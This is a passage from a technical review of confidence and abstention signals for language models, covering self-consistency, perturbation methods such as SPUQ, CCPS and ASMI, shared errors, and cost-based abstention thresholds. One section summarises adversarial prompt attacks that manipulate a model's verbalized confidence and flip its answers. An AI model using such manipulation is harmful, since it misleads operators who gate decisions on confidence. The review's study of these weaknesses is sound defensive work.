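Xu and colleagues' first test used only questions with the highest possible self-consistency. Even the strictest self-consistency threshold would have let the model answer them, yet accuracy fell to 33.8% under misleading context. In one example, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until other supposed agents in the conversation agreed on Jacob Palis.

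Xu and colleagues suspected that the fragile answers were isolated facts, which the model had memorised without knowing much about the subject. To test this, they wrote roughly eight related questions with verified answers for each fact and computed a neighbour-consistency score. The score is the share of the model's sampled answers to the main question that are correct, multiplied by the geometric mean of the same shares for the related questions. If a model always gets the main question right and gets two related questions right 90% and 40% of the time, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The score is zero if the model always gets even one related question wrong.

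They then ranked the questions that each of four models had answered with perfect self-consistency, and compared the top 35% with the bottom 35%. Depending on the kind of test, the model first saw either messages from other agents or text attributed to sources such as blogs, newspapers or academic papers. The table gives the percentage fall in accuracy after a single piece of interference.

| Model | Agents, high score | Agents, low score | Sources, high score | Sources, low score |
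|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16.0 | 25.7 | 12.8 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 17.6 | 28.8 | 14.6 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 11.3 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| OLMo2-32B | 18.7 | 28.3 | 11.8 | 19.3 |

In every row, answers with low scores lost about 1.5 to 2 times as much accuracy as those with high scores, although all had the same self-consistency. The gap was much larger at the extremes for Qwen3-30B Instruct, where messages from agents cut accuracy by 51.0% in the bottom 5% of questions and 12.3% in the top 5%, but each group had only 36 questions. The gap showed no clear trend with size across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

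Xu and colleagues call their interference mild, but that understates some of it. In some tests the other agents state a false answer, sometimes unanimously, and in others a supposedly authoritative source attributes facts about the right person to the wrong one. A reasonable person might also give way to such evidence on a point of trivia. Other tests are closer to irrelevant context, because they only add true statements about the wrong person, such as facts about Leibniz before a question whose answer is Newton. None of the tests involves rewording the question. The main tests also caused a much smaller fall than the one to 33.8%, so that figure reflects one harsh setup rather than the typical fragility of a self-consistent answer.

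The size of the fall also depended on how the model responded. Asking Qwen2.5-32B to reason step by step increased the fall in the low-scoring group from 25.7% to 31.6%. Asking Qwen3-30B Instruct to reconsider its first answer in a second turn reduced its fall from 28.8% to 16.0%. Unlike the other models, Qwen3-30B Thinking, a reasoning model, abstained more often on low-scoring questions. An operator would want this, and it suggests that the model's abstentions contained some information that its self-consistency did not.

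The neighbour-consistency score is hard to use for deciding when a system should abstain. It requires correct answers to the related questions, which an operator won't have when a user asks a new question. It also takes ten samples for each related question, or nearly 80 more per answer. Signals obtained by perturbing the question itself don't require known answers.

### Scores that hardly move

A confidence signal can appear robust in an evaluation just because it doesn't respond to anything. Xia and colleagues proposed three measures for evaluating confidence signals, one of which, "robustness", measures how stable the scores are. They kept each question fixed and varied the instruction around it in ten ways, such as changing "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". They used only the prompts whose answers had the same meaning as the default prompt's answer. Robustness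 is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence scores across those prompts, averaged over questions.

This calculation excludes every prompt on which the answer flips. Suppose a model gives answer A on six prompts and answer B on four, always with a confidence of 0.9. If A is the default answer, the calculation uses only the six prompts that gave A, and the score is 1.00 because confidence doesn't vary across them. A signal that assigned 0.9 to every answer would also score 1.00. The measure is a sound way to check that irrelevant changes don't alter the confidence in an unchanged answer, but it can't show whether confident answers are stable.

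Their other two measures keep the prompt fixed and use ten sampled answers. "Stability" is 1 minus the average spread of scores among answers with the same meaning. "Sensitivity" is how much more the scores differ between the most common and least common answers than among copies of the most common one. The simulated signal based only on question difficulty gets 1.00 for stability but 0.00 for sensitivity, so sensitivity reveals a defect that calibration and AUROC did not reveal.

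Real signals often had the same defect. The table gives averages over 11 models on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Signal | AUROC | Robustness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| SAPLMA (probe after the answer) | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| P(IK) (probe before the answer) | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

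The two most robust signals in the table also responded least to a change of answer. Verbalized confidence scored 0.99 for robustness but had the lowest AUROC of the five signals. An operator who chose a signal by its robustness would therefore pick one of the worst for deciding when to abstain. SAPLMA distinguished best between answers, but it moved more when the instruction changed. Its typical deviation was 0.11, which is enough to move many answers across a threshold.

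High sensitivity isn't enough either, because the measure ignores direction. A signal that scored wrong answers higher than right ones would count as sensitive. Xia and colleagues found only a modest correlation between sensitivity and AUROC (Kendall's rank correlation 0.26). Their tests left out self-consistency, since the measures depend on repeated samples. They point out that self-consistency would give equal scores to two contradictory answers that appeared equally often.

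### Attacks on verbalized confidence

Verbalized confidence may stay steady under harmless changes of instruction and still be easy to manipulate. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, searched for changes to prompts that would make a model state lower confidence. Some attacks made small edits to the wording, and others added text optimised for this purpose. The attacks reduced average confidence by up to 30%. Although they were designed only to lower confidence, they also changed many answers, including all the correct ones in the worst setting. Most defences that Obadinma and Zhu tried were ineffective or made matters worse.

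A falsely low score makes a gate abstain needlessly. This is a nuisance and may cause harm, but it doesn't let an error through. An attack that raised confidence in wrong answers would be more dangerous, but Obadinma and Zhu did not aim for that. Their results matter most where outsiders can write part of the prompt. Obadinma and Zhu don't estimate how often ordinary users would cause the same changes by accident.

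### Reconciling the findings

The apparently conflicting results of *ProSA* and the CHOKE study can both be right, because average confidence can be lower on fragile questions while a minority of fragile answers keep very high scores. Both studies tested versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct. In *ProSA*, its average confidence was still 0.78 on the questions where the prompt mattered most, which is consistent with the many confident errors the CHOKE study found in the same model family. InternLM2-20B's confidence fell to 0.53 on such questions, so a confidence gate might work much better on that model.

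The choice of signal explains some of the remaining differences. Token probability has the best support, since higher values go with less sensitivity to prompts and an operator can raise the threshold if too many answers that flip still pass it. A self-consistency threshold can't be raised beyond full agreement among the samples, and Xu and colleagues found that answers with full agreement vary widely in how well they resist interference. Verbalized confidence has the weakest support because it barely changes when the answer does.

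The type of perturbation probably matters even more. Changing the prompt style, adding an irrelevant paragraph from a child and having a group of agents assert a falsehood are very different tests. A threshold that keeps flips rare when the prompt style changes may fail badly when a group of agents asserts a falsehood, so an operator whose system reads text written by others can't assume that any of these signals will remain reliable.

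GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3, Mistral-7B, Gemma 2, InternLM2, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 are well behind current systems, and the two Qwen3 models, from July 2025, are newer but small. Their flip rates shouldn't be applied to today's models. But size alone didn't solve the problem in the tests that varied it, and GPT-5.1's confident switch in the cirrhosis case shows that a much stronger model can fail in the same way. Operators still have to measure how often current models do so above a given confidence threshold.

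## Using instability itself as the signal

If some fragile answers still get high confidence scores, an operator can test each answer for fragility while the system is in use. The system perturbs the question or the model's internal computation, measures how much the answer changes, and uses that measurement to compute a confidence signal.

An instability signal should be compared with ordinary confidence at equal coverage. Rejecting more answers usually lowers the error rate, and an operator could reject more just by raising the confidence threshold. Suppose a confidence gate accepts 500 of 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong. A perturbation test adds something only if it helps the operator accept 500 answers with fewer than 20 errors.

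### Rewording the question

An early method of this kind is SPUQ (sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification), which Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of the same name. In its rewording version, it works as follows:

1. The model answers the original question.
2. Another model writes several paraphrases of the question in a single call.
3. The first model answers each paraphrase.
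4. Software compares each new answer with the original one and computes the confidence signal as a weighted average of the agreement.

If y₀ is the original answer and yᵢ is the answer to paraphrase i, the signal is

c = Σ wᵢ s(y₀, yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Here s is the similarity between two answers, from 0 to 1. The weight wᵢ is the similarity between the paraphrase and the original question, so less similar paraphrases count for less.

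Gao and colleagues asked GPT-3 whether Jay-Z would reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar. It wrongly answered no, with a probability of 92%. On four paraphrases it answered yes twice and no twice, so a confidence score based on agreement between the answers, weighted equally, falls to 0.50. Yet GPT-3 gave each answer a probability between 83% and 97%. Gao and colleagues also tried averaging these probabilities instead of comparing the answers. In this example the average is 92%, which would hide the disagreement.

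Across five models and four question sets, SPUQ cut expected calibration error by about half on average. The improvement levelled off at around five variants. Some of the improvement came from a higher sampling temperature, which makes answers more varied and so lowers overconfident scores without any rewording. Expected calibration error does not measure how well the scores rank answers.

A newer comparison is less favourable to SPUQ. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares 24 methods that need only a model's outputs. On three sets of open-ended questions and four models, SPUQ had an average AUROC of 0.776, compared with 0.761 for semantic entropy and 0.783 for SelfCheckGPT, which, like semantic entropy, uses repeated samples from one prompt. All three used five samples or wordings, so rewording the question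 worked about as well as repeating it. SPUQ averaged 0.769 against semantic entropy's 0.717 for GPT-5-mini, but semantic entropy was slightly ahead for DeepSeek-V3.2.

SteerConf, the best method in the comparison at 0.826, also varies the prompt, but it uses the confidence the model states under each version as well as the answers. A method that repeats the same prompt five times, each time asking the model for several candidate answers with probabilities, reached 0.825. Varying the prompt therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for SteerConf's success.

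### Perturbing the final hidden state

Rewording requires several full runs of the model. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, proposed a method called CCPS that avoids this by altering the model's internal state. Just before a language model chooses a token, it has condensed what it has read into a long list of numbers, the final hidden state. Its output layer then converts this list into a score for every possible token. For each token of an answer, CCPS takes these steps:

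1. It calculates which change to the hidden state would lower the chosen token's probability fastest.
2. It moves the hidden state in that direction in five equal steps, up to a total distance of 20.
3. After each step, it runs the output layer again and records the new probabilities.
4. It summarises the results in 75 features.

A small neural network then turns the features for the whole answer into a probability that the answer is correct. It learns this from answers that graders have marked right or wrong.

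Some of the 75 features describe the original state, such as the entropy of the token probabilities and the gap between the top two tokens. Others describe the perturbed states, such as the average gap over the five steps and how much the new probabilities differ from the original ones. The feature closest to a margin is the distance at which a different token becomes the most probable. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that a longer distance consistently raised the predicted chance of a correct answer, and that the original entropy was also important.

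CCPS was tested on four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using exam questions from MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. Compared with the strongest earlier method, it reduced expected calibration error by about 55% and the Brier score by 21% on average, and raised AUROC by 6 percentage points. The table compares its results on multiple-choice MMLU questions with those of LitCab or calibration tuning, whichever did better on each measure. Both of these methods also learn from marked answers.

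| Model | ECE, CCPS | ECE, better rival | AUROC, CCPS | AUROC, better rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.065 | 0.107 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.063 | 0.121 | 0.816 | 0.653 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.058 | 0.082 | 0.833 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.063 | 0.432 | 0.828 | 0.672 |

CCPS improved calibration for every model, but it ranked Llama-3.1-8B's answers no better than LitCab did. For the two smallest models, calibration tuning ranked free-text answers better than CCPS did. The main comparison doesn't give error rates at equal coverage. It also doesn't show how much the perturbations contribute, since the 75 features include ordinary measures of confidence and the network benefits from training.

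A more basic limitation is that CCPS perturbs the hidden state after the model has processed the question. Its features depend only on that state and the output layer, so they can show how close the model came to choosing another token, but they can't directly show whether another wording would have led to a different state. In the cirrhosis case, the added sentence may have led GPT-5.1 to a quite different final state, in which the wrong answer was well ahead of the alternatives.

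### Masking attention heads

Another method perturbs an earlier stage of the computation, the attention layers. Each layer contains many heads, which carry information between parts of the text, and their functions overlap enough that a model can usually lose a few without harm. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models*, reasoned that a well-supported answer should survive the loss of a few heads, while a fragile one may depend on a single head.

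Their method, ASMI, first lets the model answer normally. It then switches off each head in one layer with a probability of 15%, scores the same answer again, and repeats this 40 times with different random choices. The signal is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the 40 predictions. If every run gives token A a probability of 0.7 and token B 0.3, the runs agree and the signal is zero. If 28 runs are certain of A and 12 are certain of B, the average is still 0.7 and 0.3, but the signal is 0.61. This is like separating variation between prompts from variation within them, except that the runs differ in which heads are switched off. The main version of ASMI also reduces the signal when the competing tokens are close in meaning, such as "sleep" and "sleeping".

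Kim and colleagues compared fragility with entropy, an ordinary uncertainty signal, at equal coverage. They took the half of Qwen3-4B's answers with the highest sequence probability, then rejected either the most fragile half of those or the half with the highest entropy, so both procedures accepted a quarter of all answers.

| Question set | Where the answer comes from | Errors in the confident half | After rejecting fragile answers | After rejecting high-entropy answers |
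|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabiQA | A short story in the prompt | 16.0% | 5.6% | 9.2% |
| CoQA | A passage in the prompt | 13.6% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| TriviaQA | The model's memory | 34.4% | 14.7% | 13.3% |

When the answer was in the prompt, ASMI removed clearly more errors than entropy did. In one BabiQA error, the model confidently answered that someone was in the bedroom, but a minority of the masked runs gave the right answer, the garden. When the model had to rely on memory, ASMI was slightly worse than entropy. Kim and colleagues confirmed this difference on a fourth dataset, SQuAD, by removing the passages from the prompts. ASMI did about as well as sequence probability with the passages and significantly worse without them.

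The benefit also depends on what share of answers the system accepts. At 70% to 90% coverage, adding ASMI to a selector that already used sequence probability and entropy made no measurable difference. ASMI added information almost entirely about the most confident answers, so an operator who accepts most answers would gain little. The tests covered only small models without instruction tuning, so the size of the gain may not carry over to current systems.

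### Errors that don't move

None of these methods reliably catches an error that stays the same under perturbation. If a model learned a false claim in training, it may repeat that claim for every wording and every mask, and a stability test will then make the claim look more reliable.

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, give some idea of how common such errors are. They put 130 prompts to each of four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and drew five answers to each prompt. They call their signal answer instability, but it is a form of self-consistency because the prompt never changed. All five answers matched in 421 of the 520 cases, and 40 of those answers (9.5%) were wrong. Where the answers differed, 61 of 99 (61.6%) were wrong. A gate that accepted only unanimous answers would have 81% coverage and cut the error rate from 19.4% to 9.5%, but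 it would still accept 40 of the 101 errors. Arana and colleagues didn't compare their signal with token probability, so how much it adds to token probability at equal coverage is unknown.

Larger models don't seem to make fewer stable errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all meant the same thing as the model's default answer. Across Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models of 1 to 70 billion, other errors became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly.

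Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when the errors were inconsistent, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were self-consistent. This is expected, because semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary. More worryingly, token probability also did badly on self-consistent errors, at 0.46 to 0.63, so combining it with semantic entropy would not have solved the problem.

Tan and colleagues sampled from one prompt, so rewording might have exposed some of these errors. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, comes closer to testing this. Graduate students each wrote their own prompts for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and drew 50 samples per question. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on 77% of the entries, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. On 28% of the questions, it was confidently wrong for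 every student who tried them. An average of only about 2.5 students tried each question, so this was not a thorough test of rewording, but it suggests many errors persist when the prompt changes.

Perturbation and better prompting can still help with some of these cases. Ding found that part of the apparent confidence came from the order of the options, and a tester can expose this effect by shuffling them. Asking GPT-4.1-mini for step-by-step reasoning lowered the error rate among its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

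### Errors that models share

A second model can provide a further check, since it may not have learned the same false claim. Tan and colleagues found some support for this. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They also found that combining a probe on the original model's activations with one on a second model's activations raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

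Other studies found much more overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated relationship, agreed on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Ding also found that GPT and Claude models shared confident errors more often than expected by chance.

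The form of the question probably explains much of this conflict. Tan and colleagues used free-text answers, which can be wrong in many ways. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, and a true-or-false question has one.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the true-or-false case with 15 open models. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

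p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept 4% of them. Gorbett and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.36 between probes on models from the same family, which would raise this shared rate to 9.8%. For different families the correlation was 0.26, which would give 8.2%. Choosing a second model from another family therefore helps a little, but if that model accepts 25% of false claims, the shared rate rises to 9.5%. In the actual data, pairing models from different families lowered shared errors from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe and raised them from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

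Those rates are shares of the false claims. An operator cares more about the share of jointly accepted claims that are false, which was as high as 37% for the models' text outputs. Gorbett and colleagues could detect some of these errors without an answer key by also asking about the opposite claim. A model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them. But a model that confidently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, so this check misses its error.

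### Checks from outside the model

A check is more likely to catch a stable error if it draws on something other than what the models learned. Suppose a model memorised an outdated dose limit of 10 mg per kilogram, the current limit is 5 mg per kilogram, and the patient weighs 60 kg. The model answers 600 mg under every wording, and a second model trained on the same old textbooks agrees. A calculator would catch a multiplication error but not the outdated limit, since 10 × 60 is 600. Retrieving the current drug label would reveal that the limit is outdated, provided the system finds the right label and reads it correctly.

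Software tests play a similar role. If a model is consistently wrong about how a function behaves, running the program can show the error however confident the model is, but only if a test covers that case. A human reviewer can notice errors that nobody wrote a test for, such as a dose that makes no sense for a particular patient. Reviewers help less if they learned from the same outdated source as the model, or if they see the model's answer first and go along with it.

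Kim and colleagues' results suggest that ASMI is more informative when the answer comes from a passage in the prompt. Retrieving a document before answering could therefore both correct some false beliefs and make the remaining errors easier to detect, but none of these studies tested that combination.

### Requiring both confidence and stability

A hypothetical example shows what a stability test can and can't add to a confidence gate. A system gives 1,000 answers, and the operator classifies each one by whether its confidence clears a threshold and whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded in several ways.

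| Answers | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and stable | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| Confident and unstable | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| Unconfident and stable | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Unconfident and unstable | 150 | 90 | 60% |

A gate based only on confidence accepts 750 answers, of which 36 are wrong (4.8%). One based only on stability accepts 700, of which 36 are wrong (5.1%). Neither signal is good enough alone if the operator needs an error rate near 1%. A gate that requires both confidence and stability accepts 600 answers, of which 6 are wrong (1%).

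The second condition removes 30 errors, but it also rejects 120 correct answers. Some of the improvement may not come from stability, because raising the confidence threshold until only 600 answers were accepted would also remove some of the 36 errors. If confidence doesn't help separate correct from incorrect answers among the 750, about 29 errors would remain. If it separates them well, the number might be close to 6, and the rewording test would have added almost nothing. An operator needs to measure how many errors the higher threshold leaves before adopting the test.

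The last six errors are confident and stable, so neither signal distinguishes them from the 594 correct answers. More rewordings might expose one or two. Catching the rest would require an outside check, which the operator would have to apply to all 600 answers. If that check caught two-thirds of the six errors, two would remain.

### Cost and timing

The methods differ widely in how much work they add to an answer.

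| Signal | Extra work per answer | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Almost none | Almost none |
| Self-consistency with five samples | Four more answers | Little, if the samples run in parallel |
| SPUQ with five paraphrases | One call to write them and five more answers | About one more call, if the answers run in parallel |
| CCPS | One gradient calculation and five runs of the output layer per token | Probably small |
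| ASMI | 40 partial runs of the model over the finished answer | About 2 seconds in Kim and colleagues' tests |

ASMI was faster than semantic entropy with ten samples on long prompts, but slightly slower on short ones. CCPS and ASMI also need access to the model's internals. Customers of a commercial service usually don't have that access, so rewording is often their only practical way to perturb the model.

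A signal that takes little compute can determine which answers get a test that takes more. In the hypothetical example, the gate will withhold the 250 unconfident answers whatever their stability, so their questions don't need rewording. Testing only the 750 confident answers with SPUQ takes 4,500 extra calls instead of 6,000. ASMI's results also support testing the confident answers, since ASMI added information there. The operator could stop testing a question at the first changed answer, but this would save few calls here because the 600 stable answers would still need every paraphrase. It would also be slower, since the paraphrases would have to run one after another.

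The opposite rule makes sense when the step that uses extra compute is an attempt to improve the answer. Arana and colleagues asked models to try again with step-by-step reasoning. Retrying every answer raised accuracy from 80.6% to 100% and used about 952,000 tokens, while retrying only the unstable answers raised it to 92.3% and used about 738,000. GPT-4o-mini had first answered only 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so the perfect score is surprising and the exact gains call for caution. But 92.3% accuracy on 520 cases leaves 40 errors, which is also the number of wrong answers that were stable and so were never retried.

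It therefore makes sense to have the system try again when its answer is unstable. But instability is a poor way to decide which answers to check against an outside source, because it misses stable wrong answers, which only an outside check would catch. The operator has to use other criteria to choose which confident, stable answers to check, such as how much harm an error would do or how often facts in the subject change.

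## Setting the abstention threshold from costs

When an error would do more harm, an answer should also have a higher probability of being correct before a system acts on it. An operator who can assign even rough values to the possible outcomes can calculate the threshold for a gate.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that acting on an answer gains b if the answer is right and loses l if it is wrong, while abstaining costs a. If p is the probability that the answer is right, acting is worth pb − (1 − p)l on average, and abstaining is worth −a. The system should act when the first amount is at least as large as the second, which rearranges to

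p ≥ (l − a)/(l + b)

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits this kind of rule to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed when a recognition system should reject an input instead of risking an error. The threshold depends only on the ratios between the costs, so doubling all three leaves it unchanged.

The stakes are low when an assistant tries to name a half-remembered film. A right suggestion gains 1, a wrong one loses 1 in wasted time, and making no suggestion loses 0.5 because the user has to search. The threshold is (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 1) = 0.25, so a guess is worth making if it has at least a one-in-four chance of being right. The stakes are much higher for a system that sets drug doses. A right dose gains 1, a wrong one loses 99, and abstaining loses nothing because a pharmacist can take over. The threshold is (99 − 0)/(1 + 99) = 0.99.

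In practice the pharmacist also takes time and makes mistakes. If the pharmacist is right 97% of the time and each review costs 1, handing over is worth 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 99 − 1 = −3. So a is 3 and the threshold falls to 0.96. In general, the threshold is q − r/(l + b), where r is the cost of a review and q is the reviewer's accuracy on the cases the gate would hand over, which are probably harder than average. The threshold therefore can't exceed q. When delay is very harmful, the threshold can be low even for serious decisions, such as starting antibiotics before test results arrive.

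Errors in p tend to do more damage than errors in the costs. Acting on an answer whose p is below the threshold t loses (l + b)(t − p) on average compared with abstaining. If the operator of the dosing system sets the loss from a wrong dose at 49 instead of 99, the threshold falls to 0.98, and acting on the least reliable answers that pass, those at p = 0.98, loses an average of 1 per answer. But if the costs are correct and the confidence signal is inflated, so that answers scored at 0.99 are right only 90% of the time, acting on them loses an average of 9 per answer. The rule therefore needs p to be a calibrated probability, and raw confidence scores often aren't calibrated.

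### Adjusting for fragile answers

Calibrating the score on clean test questions isn't enough either. If users will reword questions or add misleading context, p should be the accuracy the operator expects across all the likely conditions:

p = Σ wₖpₖ

Here wₖ is the chance of condition k, and pₖ is the accuracy under that condition among answers with the same score.

Suppose the dosing system gives an answer a calibrated confidence of 0.995, which clears the threshold of 0.99. But there is a 10% chance that the question contains a perturbation that lowers the accuracy of such answers to 90%. The expected accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.9855, so the system should abstain. Accounting for the perturbation changes the expected result of acting from a gain of 0.50 per answer to a loss of 0.45. With these numbers, the system should act only if the perturbation affects no more than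 about 5% of questions.

At low stakes, the adjustment rarely changes whether the system should abstain. If a film suggestion has a 60% chance of being right, and allowing for rewording lowers that to 55%, the chance is still far above the 25% threshold.

The adjustment depends on score stability as well as accuracy. In the dosing example, the score stays at 0.995 when the perturbation occurs. If the perturbation instead pushed half of the affected answers below the threshold, regardless of whether they were correct, the gate would withhold those answers without any adjustment. The expected accuracy of the answers that still cleared the threshold would be (0.9 × 0.995 + 0.05 × 0.90)/0.95 = 0.99, which is just enough to act.

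Detecting the perturbation directly would be better still. If software could flag the affected questions, the system could act on the other 90% and abstain on the flagged ones, gaining 0.45 per question overall. An operator should not apply the adjustment again if the calibration questions came from real use, with perturbations in their usual proportions, because the calibrated score already accounts for them.

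### Averages and worst cases

Instead of averaging, an operator could let the system act only if its accuracy meets the threshold under every condition on a list. This worst-case rule also leads to abstention in the dosing example, since 0.90 is below 0.99. But if the perturbation affects only 1% of questions, the average is 0.994, so the system would act under the averaging rule but still abstain under the worst-case rule, because its lowest accuracy is still 0.90.

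Averaging is defensible when the operator has good records of how often each condition occurs and the total loss is the sum of the losses from separate errors. In the 1% case, acting gains about 0.41 per answer, or roughly 4,100 over 10,000 answers, and an operator who followed the worst-case rule would lose that gain.

The worst-case rule makes more sense if an attacker can choose the condition, because past rates are then a poor guide to future ones. It can also make sense when errors cluster. Suppose the system gives 1,000 answers a day and, on one day in ten, a software fault adds the perturbation to every question. The average accuracy is still 0.9855, the same as if one question in ten were perturbed every day. But the staff would have about 5 errors to catch on most days and about 100 on days with the fault, which might be too many.

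The worst-case rule depends heavily on which conditions are listed. If the list includes a hopeless one, such as a patient's record with the weight missing, the system may never be allowed to act. A reasonable compromise is to be cautious about the probabilities of the conditions instead. If the operator knows only that the perturbation affects between 1% and 8% of questions, the cautious choice is 8%, which gives an expected accuracy of 0.987 and means abstaining.

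### Stakes and knowledge

Under the cost rule, stakes raise or lower the threshold but don't change what anyone knows. Some philosophers think stakes also affect whether a person knows something. In an example from Keith DeRose that Jason Stanley discusses in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), a couple want to deposit their wages on a Friday, but the bank has long queues. One of them remembers that it was open on a recent Saturday. If little depends on the deposit, it seems right to say that she knows the bank will be open tomorrow. That no longer seems right if an important payment will fail without the deposit, and the couple should check.

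On the traditional account, her evidence is the same in both cases, so she knows in both or in neither, and the stakes change only what is rational for her to do. Stanley argues that she knows when the stakes are low but not when they are high. He and John Hawthorne also argue in *Knowledge and Action* (2008) that people should rely on a claim when deciding what to do only if they know it. Vandenburgh's case against trusting unsafe models uses a similar premise, but it doesn't depend on the standard for knowledge rising with the stakes.

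These accounts can lead to different decisions, as three hypothetical cases show. The knowledge columns are based on the assumption that knowing the answer is both necessary and sufficient for acting on it.

| Case | Cost threshold | Expected accuracy | Cost rule | Knowledge with a fixed standard | Knowledge with a standard that rises with the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a film | 0.25 | 0.60 | Act | Abstain | Abstain |
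| Setting a dose, with an answer that a 1% perturbation makes unreliable | 0.99 | 0.994 | Act | Abstain | Abstain |
| Choosing which kidney to remove, with a very stable answer | 0.99999 | 0.9999 | Abstain | Act | Abstain |

In the film case, a 60% guess isn't knowledge, but it is clearly sensible to suggest it. Hawthorne and Stanley can reply that whoever acts on the guess knows that it is probably right. That seems correct, but it requires the person to know the answer's probability rather than the answer itself, which brings their account close to the cost rule.

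The dosing answer isn't a safe belief if a perturbation that affects 1 question in 100 counts as a close case. Requiring the system to know an answer before giving it then works much like a worst-case rule limited to close cases. Whether that is too cautious depends partly on whether an attacker could cause the perturbation.

The kidney case resembles one from Jessica Brown (2008), in which a surgeon knows which kidney to remove but should still check the patient's notes before operating. Brown's case is a problem for anyone who thinks that knowing something is always enough to justify acting on it. Stanley can answer that the surgeon doesn't know when so much is at stake, but an AI system's operator would still need the costs to work out how much the standard for knowledge should rise.

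The cost rule gives the most sensible results across these cases, provided that p allows for fragility. But the rule takes p as given, a weakness that the knowledge accounts expose. An expected accuracy of 0.994 is a poor reason to act if the operator merely guessed that the perturbation affects 1% of questions. An operator needs good grounds for the probability, but may not need to know that each answer is right.

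### RiskEval

A language model could in principle apply the cost rule itself if its prompt stated the costs. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with the RiskEval framework in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They told ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost λ points and abstaining earned 0. They also asked for a confidence score with each answer.

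In the notation above, b is 1, l is λ and a is 0, so the threshold is λ/(1 + λ). Wang and colleagues varied λ from 0.1, where a model should answer if it has at least a 9% chance of being right, to 100, where it needs at least a 99% chance. The prompt didn't include the threshold, so the models had to work it out from the penalty.

The models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference.

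Wang and colleagues then applied the rule outside the models, withholding every answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold. The table gives results for five of the models at penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions from many academic fields. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ, and always abstaining scores 0.

| Model | Average confidence | ECE | Score when the model decides | Score with the external rule |
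|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 0.73 | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 0.76 | 0.47 | −0.61 | −0.03 |

The external rule improved the scores of all ten models by 0.31 to 0.69, but all ten remained below zero, so an operator would have done better by always abstaining. The scores stayed negative because the models' confidence was badly inflated, with expected calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85. Suppose the penalty is 10 and an answer has a stated confidence of 0.95, which clears the threshold of 0.91. The operator expects to gain 0.45 points, but if such answers are right only 30% of the time, the operator loses 6.7 points on average for each one. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero largely because its stated confidence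 was low, so the rule withheld most of its answers.

On the easier GPQA Diamond questions, three of the ten models scored above zero with the external rule at these penalties, but none above 0.007. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, nine of the ten gained from the rule. The exception was GPT-5-nano. It answered nearly all the problems correctly, but its average stated confidence was only 0.81, so the rule withheld many correct answers.

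Wang and colleagues used the stated scores without recalibrating them. If they had recalibrated them on similar questions with known answers, the rule would probably have withheld almost every answer on Humanity's Last Exam and scored close to zero.

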